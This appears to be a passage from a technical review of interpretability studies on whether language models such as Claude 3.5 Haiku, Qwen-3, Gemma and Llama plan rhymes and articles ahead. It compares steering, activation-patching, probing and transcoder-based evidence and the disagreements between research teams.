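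Anthropic has since returned to the couplet without using a CLT. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They took the description of the activation at the newline, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", changed related words, and put the rebuilt activation into the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku then consistently wrote "mouse". The same replacement had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, although steering along the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions worked about half the time. The Haiku result, though also from Anthropic, makes it unlikely that the newline effect is an artefact of the CLT.

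### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the Claude finding into a definition that researchers can test on other models. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens. It engages in latent planning, meaning planning that it does not write out, if it has an internal representation of some word or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k > 1$, so $t$ is not simply the next token.
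2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce words before $t$ that "license" it, which means that they make $t$ a fitting continuation.

The study illustrates the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already have an "Austin" representation at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from naming Austin two tokens later. That would be forward planning. Backward planning would also require the "Austin" representation to help produce "is", which is unlikely because a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital. An earlier version of the study, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, already required the representation to cause both the planned word and the words leading up to it.

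Both conditions concern causes, whereas most earlier work used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a later word from the model's current activations. If a probe succeeded, researchers often took this as evidence of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could easily predict the later outputs of a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting needs no plan. A probe can also pick up information in the activations that the model never uses.

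They tested this objection on an earlier result by Dong and colleagues. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. They then trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals the model would choose. For Llama 3 8B, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first, where a score of 1 is perfect. For the Qwen-3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, the scores came close to 0.6.

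Hanna and Ameisen then used activation patching. They copied the activations at the last token of one prompt, in every layer, into another prompt that had led to a different animal. If the choice of animal was stored there, the second story should have switched to the first story's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The information was readable at that position, but the models mostly didn't depend on it there. The sentences also showed little sign of a plan. In one, "a small, curious fox" enters a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious.

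Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, similarly distinguish a "planning-compatible representation", which a probe can read, from a "causally active planning site", where replacing the activation redirects the rhyme. Without using transcoders, they tested rhyming and found planning-compatible representations in three model families, but causally active planning sites only in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

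### Choosing "a" or "an" before an unspoken noun

Hanna and Ameisen began with a plan much shorter than a line of verse. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the noun to come is "accountant". To choose the article on this basis, it must in some sense have already identified the noun. The plan reaches just one word past the next token, but it still has to satisfy both conditions: the representation of "accountant" must lead to "accountant" and also to the right article.

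They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 458 such descriptions of professions and objects. Of these, 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". Every model predicted "a" on more than 80% of the prompts that needed it. Because "a" is the more common article in English, a model can score well on these prompts without planning, so the prompts that need "an" are a better test of planning. On those, the two smallest models always chose "a", the 4-billion and 8-billion models did progressively better, and only the 14-billion model got more than 80% right.

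Failure to identify the noun isn't the main reason the smaller models fail. When the researchers supplied the right article, models with more than 4 billion parameters produced the expected noun over 80% of the time. The problem is clearer in a second task, on "is" and "are", where small models wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". They had computed the number but hadn't used it to choose the verb.

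| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation | Prompts | Result on the harder form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | "Someone who handles financial records is" | "an" (accountant) | 458 | Above 80% on "an" only at 14B |
| is / are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | "is" (1) | 360 | Perfect on "is" from 8B up |
| el / la (Spanish) | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" | "el" (pulpo, octopus) | 411 | Never above 60% on "la" |

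To find out how the models choose the article, Hanna and Ameisen built attribution graphs using per-layer transcoders (PLTs). In a typical graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", before the article. They activate features that promote words beginning with "acc", and these lead to features that promote "an". As in Claude, the planning features seem to be ordinary features for the planned word.

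The researchers then wrote a rule to find planning features automatically. A feature qualified if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts. On prompts a model had answered correctly, they set these features to zero. This made "an" less likely where it was the right answer and barely affected "a". On prompts a model had answered incorrectly, they multiplied the features by five. This greatly raised the probability of "an" where it was right and again barely affected "a".

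The asymmetry makes sense if "a" is the default and a model needs a plan only to produce "an". The boost also worked on the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they have a rudimentary form of the same mechanism. When these models got "an" wrong, they had far fewer active planning features than when they got it right. As a control, the researchers intervened on equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally hurt performance, but multiplying them never improved it.

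A simpler explanation would also fit these results. The direction in which the "accountant" features write might happen to resemble the one that raises the score of "an". That resemblance, together with a general mechanism that promotes both articles, would be enough to produce "an" without any intermediate step.

Hanna and Ameisen checked this by repeating the interventions with all other features held fixed, which left only the direct effect. Zeroing the planning features then did much less harm, and multiplying them hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, as the graphs suggest.

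In another test, the researchers boosted the same planning features in the middle of unrelated stories. The models often produced the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. Hanna and Ameisen take this as further evidence that the features don't directly promote the article. The result also shows that the features can't produce the right article unless the prompt calls for one.

A model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case choosing "an" would just be starting to spell it. Hanna and Ameisen answer that the models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is much less likely to be a single unit. Their answer is reasonable, but in both cases the planned word comes immediately after the word it influences.

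The mechanism isn't general across languages. On the Spanish task, the models had few planning features, those they had often responded to the English word, and changing them had little effect. Results were better in Chinese, where nouns need a measure word, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", that depends on the noun that follows. The researchers swapped planning features between ten sentences, and the share of swaps that produced the expected measure word rose from about 20% in the smallest model to 52% in the largest. Direct effects alone accounted for about half of this, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

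### How Qwen-3 finds a rhyme

To avoid couplets that the models might have memorised, Hanna and Ameisen had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 write 985 first lines on 43 topics, from war to food. The five smaller models then wrote second lines, and the researchers used a pronunciation dictionary to check whether the last words rhymed. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting pairs that share only the vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

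The researchers built graphs for up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In the larger models, the graphs showed a fairly consistent process that differs from the one in Claude. In one couplet, the first line ends in "stayed" and the second is "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The 14-billion-parameter model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. About halfway through, features that indicate the approaching end of a line become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line's end. The heads then bring features for the sound "-ayed" into the second line, and these eventually promote "laid".

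An attribution graph treats attention as fixed, so it can't establish the middle of this account. The researchers tested it by intervening in the models and letting attention respond. They found the following:

- Boosting the "near end of line" features early in the second line made models larger than 0.6 billion parameters rhyme more than two tokens too soon. Some kept on rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".
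- Suppressing those features cut the rate of successful rhymes below 20% in the larger models, from 100% on the couplets selected for the test. The lines stayed fluent, so the intervention hadn't simply broken the models.
- Suppressing the "end of line" features on the first line had a similar effect, as one would expect if they tell attention heads where to look.
- Diverting just the five attention heads most affected by these features also reduced rhyming, but by 20 to 30 percentage points less than suppressing the features did.

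This is good evidence that the model stores a sound at the end of the first line and uses it only near the end of the second, to produce the rhyme. Whether this counts as planning depends on whether the stored sound also affects the earlier words of the second line.

### Does the new line lead up to the new rhyme?

To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen replaced one rhyme sound with another at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and injected the features for a new sound, taken from a random couplet, at seven times their usual strength, having chosen both numbers by trial and error. In the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, about 40% of the second lines took the new rhyme, or up to 60% counting vowel-only rhymes. This effect is substantial, since these models rhyme only around 60% of the time without interference, and it shows that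 they plan ahead, at least for the sound.

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the two largest models, the steered line departed from the original sooner than a randomly resampled line did. But a line can change without preparing for the new rhyme. If the new sound is "-ight", for example, a line beginning "Hope burns among the" would differ from the original without favouring "light", whereas one beginning "Hope flickers in the fading" would lead naturally to it.

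The researchers therefore removed the last word from both the original and the steered line, and asked the model to complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had chosen the words in the steered line to lead to that rhyme, they should have made it easier to reach, but they made almost no difference. Without steering, the model still completed the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original line. That comparison is unfair because the researchers had kept only couplets that rhymed to begin with. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that strong backward planning is absent, though the results for the 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models slightly favour it.

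The choice of features may account for part of this negative result. The Claude experiment changed features for whole words at the newline, while the Qwen-3 test changed features for sounds at the end of the first line. A writer who has decided on "rabbit" can prepare for it with "like a starving", but knowing only that the line must end in "-it" gives a writer much less to prepare for. The researchers also say that their automatic rule for finding sound features missed many of them. So the experiment shows that Qwen-3's rhyme sounds don't shape the words leading up to the rhyme, but a separate test would be needed to rule out planned words that the transcoders failed to capture.

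### Steering ordinary prose towards a word

Some of the 14-billion-parameter model's graphs contained features for a particular word shortly before that word appeared. In one couplet, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suspected that the model uses such features to plan short phrases, though not whole lines.

They tested this on fragments of simple children's stories, where a model has no special reason to be planning. For each model they took the ten words with the most such features, set the features to three, five or seven times their original values, and let the model continue the story. They then asked whether the continuation contained the word, whether it was coherent up to that point, and whether the preceding words had changed to accommodate it. A program checked the first, a Claude model judged the second, and the researchers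 judged the third by hand on 100 examples per model. (On a sample that they also rated for coherence, they agreed with Claude 80% of the time.)

Some continuations fit the idea of a local plan. Steering changed one continuation from a girl seeing a cat and starting to follow it to a girl who "saw a cat in the night", and steering towards "dream" produced phrases such as "a recurring dream". Larger models succeeded more often, but even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three requirements in only about 10% of examples. Steering too strongly made models repeat the word or insert it where it didn't belong. The researchers' best guess is that these features promote stock phrases that end in the word. This would satisfy both of their conditions, but it involves much less planning than composing a whole line around "rabbit".

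### Planning and model size

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that both kinds of planning improve with scale in Qwen-3, that forward planning develops first, and that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14 billion parameters. They think models learn to plan task by task, where planning most reduces their training error. The choice between "a" and "an" comes up far more often in ordinary text than rhyming couplets do.

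They also suggest that ordinary pretraining creates little pressure to plan. During pretraining, a model always sees the correct earlier words, whatever it would have written itself. If it fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the noun is no harder to predict. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs might create more pressure, because the model then has to continue from the words it chose earlier. The study does not clearly support this. The Qwen-3 models without instruction training did slightly better than the instruction-tuned ones on the article task, but much worse on "is" and "are".

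The study covers one family of models and a few simple tasks, because transcoders weren't available for comparable models from other families. The largest model it examined with transcoders is probably far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Claude may do long-range planning even though Qwen-3 doesn't. But the trend within Qwen-3 may not continue up to Claude's size.

Other studies disagree about the model size at which planning begins. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) used tests without transcoders and report implicit planning in models with 1 billion parameters or more. *Planning or Improvisation?* describes the newline plan as "not recovered" in small open models. The studies disagree partly because they use different standards for what counts as a plan.

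### Planning and improvisation in Gemma 2

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a particularly explicit standard for planning and applied it to Gemma 2 2B, including on the "grab it" couplet. They used sparse autoencoders on MLP layer outputs instead of transcoders. When the model is about to produce one token and will later produce another, $y_m$, a feature at an earlier position counts as planning for $y_m$ if it passes two tests.

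The first test, future-token encoding, is whether the feature promotes the later token, $y_m$. This token must be among those with the highest scores in $W_U d$, where $d$ is the feature's decoder direction and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. The second test, precursor influence, is whether the feature also affects the tokens leading up to $y_m$. The researchers steer against the feature at its own position and let the model write the rest again. The next token must change, at least one token between it and $y_m$ must change, and $y_m$ must disappear from the output.

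If a feature promotes $y_m$ but influences it only at the last moment, the researchers count it as improvisation. They record "can't say" if $y_m$ already appears in the prompt or if steering produces nonsense. This standard is stricter than requiring forward planning alone. Qwen-3's stored rhyme sounds would probably fail the first test because they don't represent a particular word.

Testing every feature at every position would be impractical, because 26 layers, about 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens give more than 40 million combinations for one prompt. The researchers first find a smaller set, typically 20,000 to 30,000, that is enough to recover at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token. From this set, they keep the features that promote a later token, group those at the same place that promote the same token, and steer each group as a unit. For groups that pass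 this steering test, they work backwards to find the earliest position at which the plan appears.

On the carrot couplet, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no features passed both tests at any point in the line. The researchers inspected the roughly 26,000 features behind the word "habit". One group responded to sounds such as "et", and another to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab". Features promoting "habit" mattered only at the end. Nainani and colleagues conclude that Gemma improvised, combining sound and theme at the last moment, as Anthropic had originally expected Claude to do.

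There is reasonable evidence that Gemma improvised the rhyme in this couplet. But Claude also showed no planned-word features in about half of the poems Anthropic examined, so one couplet without a plan can't establish that Gemma never plans its rhymes.

The same pipeline did find planning when Gemma wrote code. The researchers could label 24 of 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned model solves, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as element 1. Features that promote "1" were active before the model wrote the part of the command that uses it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket early and left out the sorting rule. In another problem, suppressing features for "sort" made the model begin a different, incorrect program.

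One of the published cases shows that the two tests can be too lenient. The task was to find the $n$th tetrahedral number, and the correct formula contains the factor $(n+2)$. The researchers trace the plan for "2" back to a feature on the word "find" in the instruction. But "find" comes before "tetrahedral number" in the prompt, and a language model's activity at one token can't depend on later ones, so the model had no information yet about which formula it would need. The feature may have influenced the answer, but it can't have held a plan for it. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features pass both tests even though only one of the ten tokens they promote most is related to the task.

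The team also gave the 24 labelled problems to the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has no instruction training. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features promoting both "2" and a competing minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus sign restored the right one. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction training refines planning that the base model can already do. But there were only 13 planning problems, all chosen because the instruction-tuned model solves them, and they may just have been harder than the improvisation problems.

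## Rhyme planning tested by steering and patching, without transcoders

Most of the evidence on rhyming in Claude, Qwen-3 and Gemma 2 2B comes from features learned by transcoders, which are auxiliary networks. If a transcoder has no feature for a planned word, a model that planned the word will appear to have improvised it. Two teams have avoided this problem by working only with the model's own activations, so a transcoder's reconstruction errors or skipped steps can't affect their results. Their methods can also be used on almost any open model.

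They are also cheap. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models for about $600 to $800 of computing, according to the project's page on the funding site Manifund. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the authors, welcomed the project there as a way of checking results from elaborate techniques with very simple ones. (Another author, Callum McDougall, also worked on the Claude study.)

The drawback is that these methods can change a rhyme without showing whether the model had stored a word, a sound or a topic.

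### One vector, added at one token

Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. To steer from family 1 to family 2, they took the difference between the average activations on the two sets of lines:

$$s^{(\ell,i)}_{1\to 2} = 1.5\,\left(\bar{x}^{(\ell,i)}_{2} - \bar{x}^{(\ell,i)}_{1}\right),$$

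where $\bar{x}^{(\ell,i)}$ is the average residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $i$. The position was either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. They added the vector at that single token and let the model write the second line normally. For each pair of families they chose the layer and position with the largest effect, then generated 1,000 second lines, 50 for each test prompt.

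The team tested models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Llama 3 families, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used both the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model except Qwen-3 32B, which has no public base version. In most models, steered lines took the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines took the original one. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed worst without steering. In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed a first line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

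Steering at the last word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it was slightly weaker than steering at the last word. In Gemma 2 9B, the team also steered at the newline with sparse autoencoder features, which changed the rhyme from "-eep" to "-ight" in 832 of 1,000 lines. The "-ight" feature was active on the newline after the first line but not on the newline after the second, when there was no rhyme left to find. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B showed no such activity at the newline, which fits with newline steering failing in that model.

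*Planning or Improvisation?* reran the steering on Llama 3.2 3B, where the rhyme rate fell from 60% to 30%. It criticises the use of one multiplier for all models, because the vectors' lengths ranged from 4.0 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, where steering increased rhyming instead of reducing it. The difference in length may be harmless, since each vector is a difference between activations the model itself produces, and some models have larger activations. The rerun also steered at a fixed depth, four-fifths of the way up the model, whereas Maar and colleagues looked for the best layer. Still, the criticism is a good reason not to read much into small differences between model families.

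### Regenerating the last word

A new rhyme at the end of the line is at most evidence of forward planning. To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second. The model had to complete a fragment such as "And stood for years, enduring every" with nothing to indicate that it should rhyme. If it still produced "trick", or another word ending in "-ick", more often than chance, the earlier words in the line must have made that rhyme more likely. The team estimated chance from how often the regenerated words fell into the other rhyme families.

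Every model scored above chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original. The team concludes that implicit planning is a "universal mechanism" present in models with 1 billion parameters or more, though weaker in small models and stronger after instruction training.

This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's finding that Qwen-3 does little backward planning for rhymes, even at 14 billion parameters. Whether the two findings actually conflict depends on what each test measures, which is easier to see after the evidence about where models store the rhyme.

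### Planning an answer before its article

Maar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on questions with one-noun answers. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart", and computed vectors from 13 questions about each noun. Steering an "eye" question towards "heart" made "heart" a more common answer, though much less common than for a real question about the heart. It also shifted the article from "an" to "a" in all 23 models.

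Hanna and Ameisen tested the same one-word lookahead, but in their study only the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 chose "an" reliably. The prompts may explain much of the gap between the two studies' results. Maar and colleagues began each prompt with two worked answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", and kept only questions that at least two of three small models had answered correctly. They also measured a shift in how often each article appeared, which can happen even in a model that often gets the article wrong.

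A harder version required Gemma 3 27B to complete "Now there" after a question such as how many keys remain if there were 7 and 4 were lost. The team steered at the question mark. When the true answer was 3, steering towards 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. For the question about keys, the rates were 93% and 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so the vector must have changed the number as well as the verb. But steering from 1 to 3 changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases and never changed the number, so in that direction the vector seems to have carried the grammatical plural but not the planned answer.

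### What probes and patches find at the newline

Ma and Rui, two researchers at Stanford University, asked more specifically where a model stores information about a coming rhyme. First, they had each model complete 1,200 couplets and used linear probes to predict the final word from the activation at a single position. The newline came about eight tokens before that word on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead were no more accurate than guesses based only on token frequency. In couplets, probes at the newline were far more accurate, and they also beat probes at positions inside the second line.

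In the largest models, the newline seems to hold unusually good information about the rhyme. The accuracy gap between the newline and the first token after it grew from 0.11 in Gemma 3 1B to 0.38 in Gemma 3 27B. In Qwen-3 and Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was indistinguishable from zero, but it was clear in the largest model of each family.

However, a probe can predict the rhyme word even if the model has no plan, since "night" is a good guess from an activation that only records "fright". So Ma and Rui then used activation patching.

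For this they wrote five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She wandered home alone into the dark" and the same line ending in "night". They ran the model on the "night" version, copied its residual stream at one position into the "dark" run, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "night". The last words in each pair have similar meanings, so the patch changed the sound much more than the topic. The table gives the results for ten of the 14 models with every layer patched at once.

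| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

*Share of 100 second lines that took the other line's rhyme: five prompt pairs, 20 samples each.*

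Only Gemma 3 27B responded strongly at the newline, and no other model exceeded 7%. Probes also found rhyme information there in Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but changing it made almost no difference to what those models wrote. So in rhyming, as in the children's stories that Hanna and Ameisen tested, a successful probe is poor evidence that the model uses the information the probe finds.

When Ma and Rui patched the newline one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B, the effect was largest at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the other rhyme. The 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the rate varied from 40% to 90% across the five pairs. Five pairs are enough to distinguish this model from the others, but too few to establish how it handles rhymes in general. Tests with steering vectors, computed from 100 lines in each of ten rhyme families, support the result. Steering at the newline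 in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma 3 27B redirected 85% to 95% of lines, but newline steering had no visible effect in Qwen-3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B.

### The handoff in Gemma 3 27B

In the early layers of Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word of the first line redirects the rhyme and patching the newline does nothing. Around layer 30 of 62, patching the newline starts to redirect the rhyme and patching the last word stops doing so, a change Ma and Rui call a handoff.

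The timing makes sense if attention heads copy the rhyme from the word to the newline at about that depth. Patching the word at layer 10 changes the rhyme before the heads copy it, so the newline receives the new rhyme. Patching the word at layer 40 is too late because the heads have already copied the original rhyme. Patching the newline at layer 10 fails because the heads later write the original rhyme there.

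To find these heads, the researchers ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word. Three heads, in layers 28 and 30, put at least 95% of their attention on that word. Patching any single head, or the top three together, had no measurable effect. Patching the top five together made 46% of lines end with the other rhyme.

That patch replaced the five heads' entire outputs at the newline, including information from other words. A stricter version isolated the effect of the rhyme word through these heads. The researchers first ran the original prompt with only the rhyme word's activation replaced and recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This redirected 57% of lines, compared with 63% when they replaced the newline's whole residual stream at the best layer. Patching randomly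 chosen heads redirected none. Patching more of the top-ranked heads didn't raise the rate, and with 15 heads it fell to 32%.

In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced the later part of the route, from the first line into the second. Two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 attend from the words of the second line to both the rhyme word and the newline. The researchers left the model unsteered but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from a steered run. In four couplets, this recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the original and the new wording. The heads attend to the same two places throughout the second line, but they usually affect the next word only near the end of the line.

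It isn't clear why these two models use the newline and the others don't. Size alone can't explain it, since Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than either. Tokenization alone can't explain it either. Gemma models tokenize the comma and the newline separately, while Qwen-3 and Llama merge them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models show no newline effect.

### A plan or only a cue

The two teams' measurements agree closely. Both can redirect the rhyme in most models by intervening on the activation at the last word of the first line, but in very few by intervening at the newline. They disagree about what the last-word result means. Maar and colleagues count it as forward planning because the activation there encodes a property of a word the model hasn't yet written. Ma and Rui say the model "conditions on" the rhyme word, and they look for planning at the newline.

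The second reading is safer because a model that doesn't plan could produce the same result. Such a model would write most of the second line without using the first line's sound, then attend back to the last word of the first line and pick a word that rhymes with it. If a researcher changed "brick" to "pain" in the activations at that word, the model would later use the changed cue and end its line in "-ain", just as it would if someone had edited the prompt.

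The depth of the interventions makes this worry more serious. Ma and Rui's examples of successful last-word patches come from layers 0, 1, 2 and 10, where the activation probably still mostly represents the word itself. Maar and colleagues considered a related objection, that their vector might only replace the ending token shared by one rhyme family with that of another. They showed that most of their rhyming words are single tokens with no shared ending token. But a vector that swaps one sound for another would be enough to redirect a model that improvises.

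The same objection applies to the forward planning that Hanna and Ameisen report in Qwen-3, because they changed sound features at the end of the first line. Their graphs even favour the cue reading, since the model retrieves the sound only well into the second line.

A newline has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from processing the first line. The Gemma 3 27B result is therefore stronger evidence of planning than any last-word result, but it doesn't prove that the model plans. The model might copy "-ight" to the newline and use it only to choose the last word of the next line. Ma and Rui can't rule this out because they counted rhymes and didn't examine the words leading up to them. Their prompts even supplied the opening words of the second line, such as "and then she".

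One small experiment suggests that the newline can encode more than a rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues computed vectors at the newline from first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light", then applied them after a line ending in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a change in the rhyme sound couldn't explain a preference for one of them. The vectors changed a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. But lines that suggest "night" are also likely to be about darkness, so the vector may have encoded that topic instead of a planned word.

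### Does regeneration answer the objection?

The regeneration test is the best evidence against the cue objection because it measures the words before the rhyme. If a model used the cue only to pick the last word, the rest of the line would favour no particular rhyme, and the regeneration score would fall to chance. The score stayed above chance in all 23 models.

However, a model can score above chance without planning in two ways. One is by choosing where to end the line. Suppose a half-written line leads naturally to an "-ight" word 10% of the time, and the model can end the line at any of three independent points. If it stops at the first point where such a word fits, about 27% of its lines (1 − 0.9³) will end after words that lead naturally to the rhyme. The regeneration score would then be well above the 10% expected by chance, even though the model chose no earlier word for the sake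 of the rhyme. Cutting every line at a fixed word, regardless of where the model ended it, would remove this advantage.

The other is a shared topic. Lines that end in "light", "night" and "bright" tend to contain similar imagery, so a vector averaged over them may encode that imagery as well as the sound. The vector could then promote "golden" for its meaning, and "golden" happens to lead to "light". For some rhyme families the team balanced how often each rhyming word appeared, which prevents one word from dominating the average but doesn't remove a theme the words share. The near-synonyms that Ma and Rui used would be a better control.

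These objections weaken the evidence for planning in a 1-billion-parameter model more than in large models, because a small excess over chance is easier to produce by accident. Even a sound regeneration result wouldn't show when the model chose the rhyme. A model could retrieve "-ight" three words before the end, write "in a golden" to prepare for "light", and pass the test. This meets both teams' definitions of backward planning, but the plan covers only a phrase, not the whole line. The two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B mostly act late in the line, which is consistent with this kind of short-range planning.

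It also helps explain why Hanna and Ameisen found so little. They too removed the last word and had the model complete the line, but they kept the first line. The model could attend back to it for a rhyme, so a modest influence from the preceding words would hardly show. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so those words were the only source of a preference. The table compares what each test would find in a model that only uses a cue at the end of the line.

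| Test | Result | Could a model without a plan give this result? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the last word of the first line (Maar and colleagues; Ma and Rui) | Redirects the rhyme in most models | Yes |
| Change the newline (Maar and colleagues; Ma and Rui) | Strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Yes, if it copies the cue there |
| Complete the line without the first line (Maar and colleagues) | Above chance in all 23 models | Only through convenient stopping or a shared topic |
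| Complete a steered line with the first line present (Hanna and Ameisen) | Steered wording barely helps the new rhyme | Yes |

### The strongest open case

Gemma 3 27B is the open model that most resembles Claude, since it responds at the newline and scores well on regeneration. Ma and Rui leave open whether it reads the newline in ordinary writing or only responds when someone inserts a foreign activation there. In an experiment that bears on this question, Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word of the first line, to the newline, or to both. The model rhymed badly when both were blocked. It still rhymed and planned well when only one was blocked, though its regeneration score was highest with neither blocked.

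So Gemma 3 27B can apparently get a rhyme from an unaltered newline when it has no access to the word itself, assuming that the block applied only to the second line and the newline could still read the word. It can also rhyme without the newline, which therefore seems to add a second route rather than replace the first. In Claude, by contrast, steering worked only at the newline, though the frozen attention in that test could have hidden a second route. *Planning or Improvisation?* reports that patching the newline failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, so the newline does not play the same role in every Gemma model.

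A search of research preprints found no attribution-graph study of rhyming in Gemma 3 27B, although Google has released per-layer transcoders for the model. A graph could show whether the features at the newline represent a sound such as "-ight" or a particular word such as "night". Neither patching nor an averaged vector can distinguish the two.

Researchers could test for backward planning without an attribution graph. They could take two first lines that end in near-synonyms, patch the activations at the newline from one into the other, and let Gemma 3 27B write the whole second line. They would then remove the first line and cut the second at a fixed word. If the remaining words still made the patched rhyme more likely, a shared topic or a convenient stopping point could not easily explain the result. If they made no rhyme more likely, the model would seem to store a cue at the newline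 and use it only when it reaches the rhyme.

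## A stress test of the newline result on small open models

The most specific evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes is that injecting a new word changed the end of the line only when it was injected at the newline before that line. In April 2026, Éric Jacopin reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that steering two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, also worked at a single position, and called this the first independent replication of Claude's planning site. In a July revision, after peer review, Jacopin acknowledged that steering had worked at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, rather than at the newline. Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?*, released in September, tested much more carefully whether anything like the Claude result appears in small models.

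### The replication and its correction

In the April experiment, the prompt was a four-line poem without its last word. The third line ended in "about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and injected a feature for "around", at one token position at a time. The probability of "around" as the next word rose to 0.457 when the intervention was at the last position, but stayed near 5 in 100 million at every other position.

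Plotted by position, the Gemma result looks like the Claude result, a flat line with one spike, but the spikes mean different things. In Claude, the newline came several tokens before the rhyme, so attention had to carry the injected word forward. The Gemma injection was at the position where the model predicts its next word. A feature that writes "around" into the residual stream there raises that word's score directly, even in a model that never plans.

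The paper mentions the difference in position but treats the pattern as the same. Its other comparisons with Claude are also weaker than they look. One table compares a steering success of 70% for Claude with 52.2% for Gemma and 77.7% for Llama. The Claude figure is the share of cases in which the line ended with the injected word, while the Gemma and Llama figures are the injected word's probability in each model's single best case. In the Gemma tests that produced the 52.2% figure, that probability reached 10% in only 16 of 264 combinations of prompt and injected word, and the median was below one in a billion.

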